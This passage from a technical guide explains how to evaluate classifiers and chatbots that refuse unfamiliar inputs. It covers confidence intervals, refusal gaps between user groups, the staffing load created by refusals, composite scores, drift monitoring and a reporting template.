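Related inputs should stay together in each draw. In the wound study, the 1,138 images of normal skin came from 347 photographs, and many of the images were flipped, rotated or blurred copies. Han and colleagues resampled each photograph together with all its copies, because resampling the images individually would have treated the copies as independent evidence.

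A bootstrap interval computed with a fixed threshold also leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) resampled the data used to set the threshold as well, which widened their intervals by about a tenth. Bootstrapping cannot account for kinds of unknown input that are missing from the test.

### Groups that the system refuses more often

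An overall rate can meet a requirement even when the system serves one group of users badly. Suppose 5% of the bank's known queries come from customers writing in a second language, and the assistant handles 50% of their queries correctly and 90% of everyone else's. CCR is 0.88, above the minimum of 0.85. With a URR of 0.90, the harmonic mean is 0.89, only one point lower than if the assistant handled 90% of both groups' queries correctly.

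According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold rejects cases from the smallest subgroups most often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups.

Sahoo and colleagues measure the problem with a coverage gap, the share of all inputs accepted minus the share accepted in the least accepted group. They tested three pretrained vision-language models on photographs of water birds and land birds, some shown against the wrong background. They measured confidence as the difference between the two largest logits. At a threshold meant to accept 80% of images, the gaps were 13, 22 and 16 percentage points. A gap of 22 points means the system accepts only about 58% of the worst-affected group.

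Using the largest logit instead reduced the gaps to between four and six points but raised the error rate among accepted images by about two points. In another test, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change had a smaller effect on the gap and raised the error rate in the worst setting by five to seven points.

A smaller gap in refusals between groups doesn't by itself show that a system has improved, because adding random noise to the confidence values also narrows the gap. The researchers therefore compared each method with adding noise. For one of the three models in the second test, adding noise to the original confidence values did at least as well as using the largest logit, on both the gap and the error rate.

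An approver can follow much the same procedure:

1. Set one threshold on separate data, without using group labels.
2. Apply it to the test and compute the acceptance rate, CCR and error rate among accepted inputs for each group.
3. Add a Wilson interval to each rate, and withhold the error rate for groups with fewer than 25 accepted inputs.
4. Use a paired bootstrap that resamples within each group to compare possible replacements.

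Even 25 inputs is very few. With five errors among 25 accepted inputs, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 9% to 39%. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on audits of clinical models, points out that an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal it.

Computing AUROC for each group doesn't replace this check, because groups can have similar AUROCs but very different error rates at a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) made 524 comparisons between groups of patients. The false positive rate differed significantly in 478 of them, but AUROC in only 234. One model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 34 of 100 radiographs of Asian patients without one, compared with 11 of 100 for Hispanic or Latino patients. That model's AUROC did not differ significantly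 between racial groups. The study concerns diagnosis, but a refusal threshold works the same way.

How often a system correctly refuses can also depend on the user. *Hearsay* (2026) asked vision-language models for diagnoses without attaching an image, so every answer other than a refusal was a fabrication. It varied the patient's stated demographics across 13 descriptions, and the refusal rate depended on the description in six of nine combinations of model and medical field. URR therefore also needs a breakdown by group wherever unknown inputs come from identifiable users.

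Test labels can hide a system's failure to serve a group of users. In *HINT3*, the annotators marked messages in non-Latin scripts or mixed languages as out of scope. Refusing every such message raises a chatbot's URR, even if the customer is asking about a supported service. Refusal can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions may use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would rather not serve.

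Finally, users whose inputs the system accepts may still get unequal results. In one income-prediction task in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), false negative rates differed by up to 0.4 between demographic groups after the classifier had refused its uncertain cases. A method that also refused predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest difference to 0.2.

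### What happens after a refusal

Someone or something has to deal with each refused input. The number of refusals depends on the traffic and on *r*, the share of known inputs that the system refuses, which CCR alone doesn't reveal. With prevalence π and URR *b*, the share of refused inputs that are truly unknown is

π*b* / (π*b* + (1 − π)*r*)

Suppose an assistant meets both of the bank's requirements, with a CCR of 0.85 and a URR of 0.90, and refuses 10% of known queries. The table shows what happens to 100,000 queries a month.

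| Prevalence | Unknown queries refused | Known queries refused | Total refusals | Share truly unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 50% |
| 18% (the intent test set) | 16,200 | 8,200 | 24,400 | 66% |

On the test set, two thirds of the refusals would be correct, but in traffic with 1% unknown queries, the assistant would send staff 11 known queries for every unknown one. The 10,800 monthly refusals would take 540 hours at three minutes each. A team that can handle only 5,000 cases a month would need the assistant to refuse at most about 4% of known queries. That requires a lower threshold, which might make the assistant miss the minimum for URR.

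Medical screening has the same difficulty. In *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), 261 of 10,982 skin lesions were melanomas, and two models had the same AUROC of 0.949. When each caught 95% of the melanomas, the first raised 3,157 false alarms and the second 2,469. About 7% of the first model's alarms were correct, compared with about 9% of the second's. A clinic would have noticed the 688 extra false alarms despite the equal AUROCs.

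A system can have a good F1 score and still be poor at refusing messages. Zaera and colleagues tested UDRIL on 6,492 messages from a deployed dialogue system. When the fine-tuned language model judged every message, F1 was 0.850 and in-scope accuracy was 0.856. But the system caught only 70% of out-of-scope messages, and just 51% of its refusals were correct. If every refused message went to a human agent, about half of the messages agents received would be ones the assistant should have handled.

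Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Zaera and colleagues mention sending a standard reply, passing the query to a human agent, or updating the system to extend what it covers. Passing a valid query to an agent takes longer, but the customer still gets an answer. A customer who gets only a standard reply may give up. In the wound application, a refused region receives no stage, and Han and colleagues warn clinicians not to take this to mean that no ulcer is present.

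Suppliers can test the handoff to a human separately. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), a study of an agent that directs customers to the right help, reports precision and recall above 90% for its handoffs. The tests included synthetic scenarios, and precision would be lower in practice if customers needed a handoff less often than in the tests.

### When a composite is enough

A composite score is adequate for early screening, such as reducing a hundred methods to five, if the developer keeps methods within sampling error of the cut-off and checks that systems much stronger on one measure than the other weren't eliminated for the wrong reason. Jaeger and colleagues favour a single score for ranking confidence methods because reporting accuracy and detection separately leaves readers to decide how to weight them.

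The developer can also use the cost-based weighted score to choose between systems once the operator has stated the expected traffic and the cost of each mistake. The developer should first remove the systems that fail any fixed requirement, then rank the rest by score.

Sometimes the goal is to estimate an aggregate. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used classifiers to estimate how common each type of AI security incident is. One classifier never answered "out of scope", although about 38% of the hand-labelled incidents were. After a statistical correction, its estimates of the category shares were as accurate as those of an ensemble of newer models, and none of the newer models changed the ranking of risks. The classifier was good enough for that ranking, but it would be a poor choice for categorizing individual incidents.

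A composite also works for tracking one system over time, provided that the formula, threshold and method of sampling test inputs stay the same. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses a method called CUSUM to detect changes in performance. CUSUM usually subtracts a small allowance from each shortfall below a target and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the target H-score is 0.80, the allowance is 0.01 and the alarm limit is 0.10. If the weekly score falls to 0.77 and stays there, a total starting at zero grows by 0.02 a week and reaches the limit in the fifth week.

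The operator should plot CCR and URR alongside the composite, because a fall in one rate can cancel out a rise in the other.

### A reporting template

The example column uses the first classifier from the section on measuring accuracy, with 900 balance queries and 100 fraud reports as its known inputs. The threshold, traffic and staffing figures are invented. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

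| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements, set before the test | CCR at least 0.85, URR at least 0.90 |
| Threshold and how the developer chose it | 0.60, set on separate surrogate unknowns |
| Known inputs | 1,000: 800 correct, 60 mislabelled, 140 refused |
| CCR | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.82) |
| Unknown inputs, listed by kind | 250 queries about unsupported services: 175 refused |
| URR, for each kind | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.75) |
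| Composite, with formula and standard error | Harmonic mean of CCR and URR: 0.747, standard error 0.017 |
| Group with the lowest CCR | Fraud reports: 35 of 100 correct (0.26 to 0.45) |
| Expected traffic | 100,000 queries a month, 1% unknown |
| Expected refusals | 14,560 a month, of which 4.8% are truly unknown |
| Who handles refusals, and their capacity | Call centre, 10,000 cases a month |
| Decision | Reject: both rates are too low and refusals exceed capacity |
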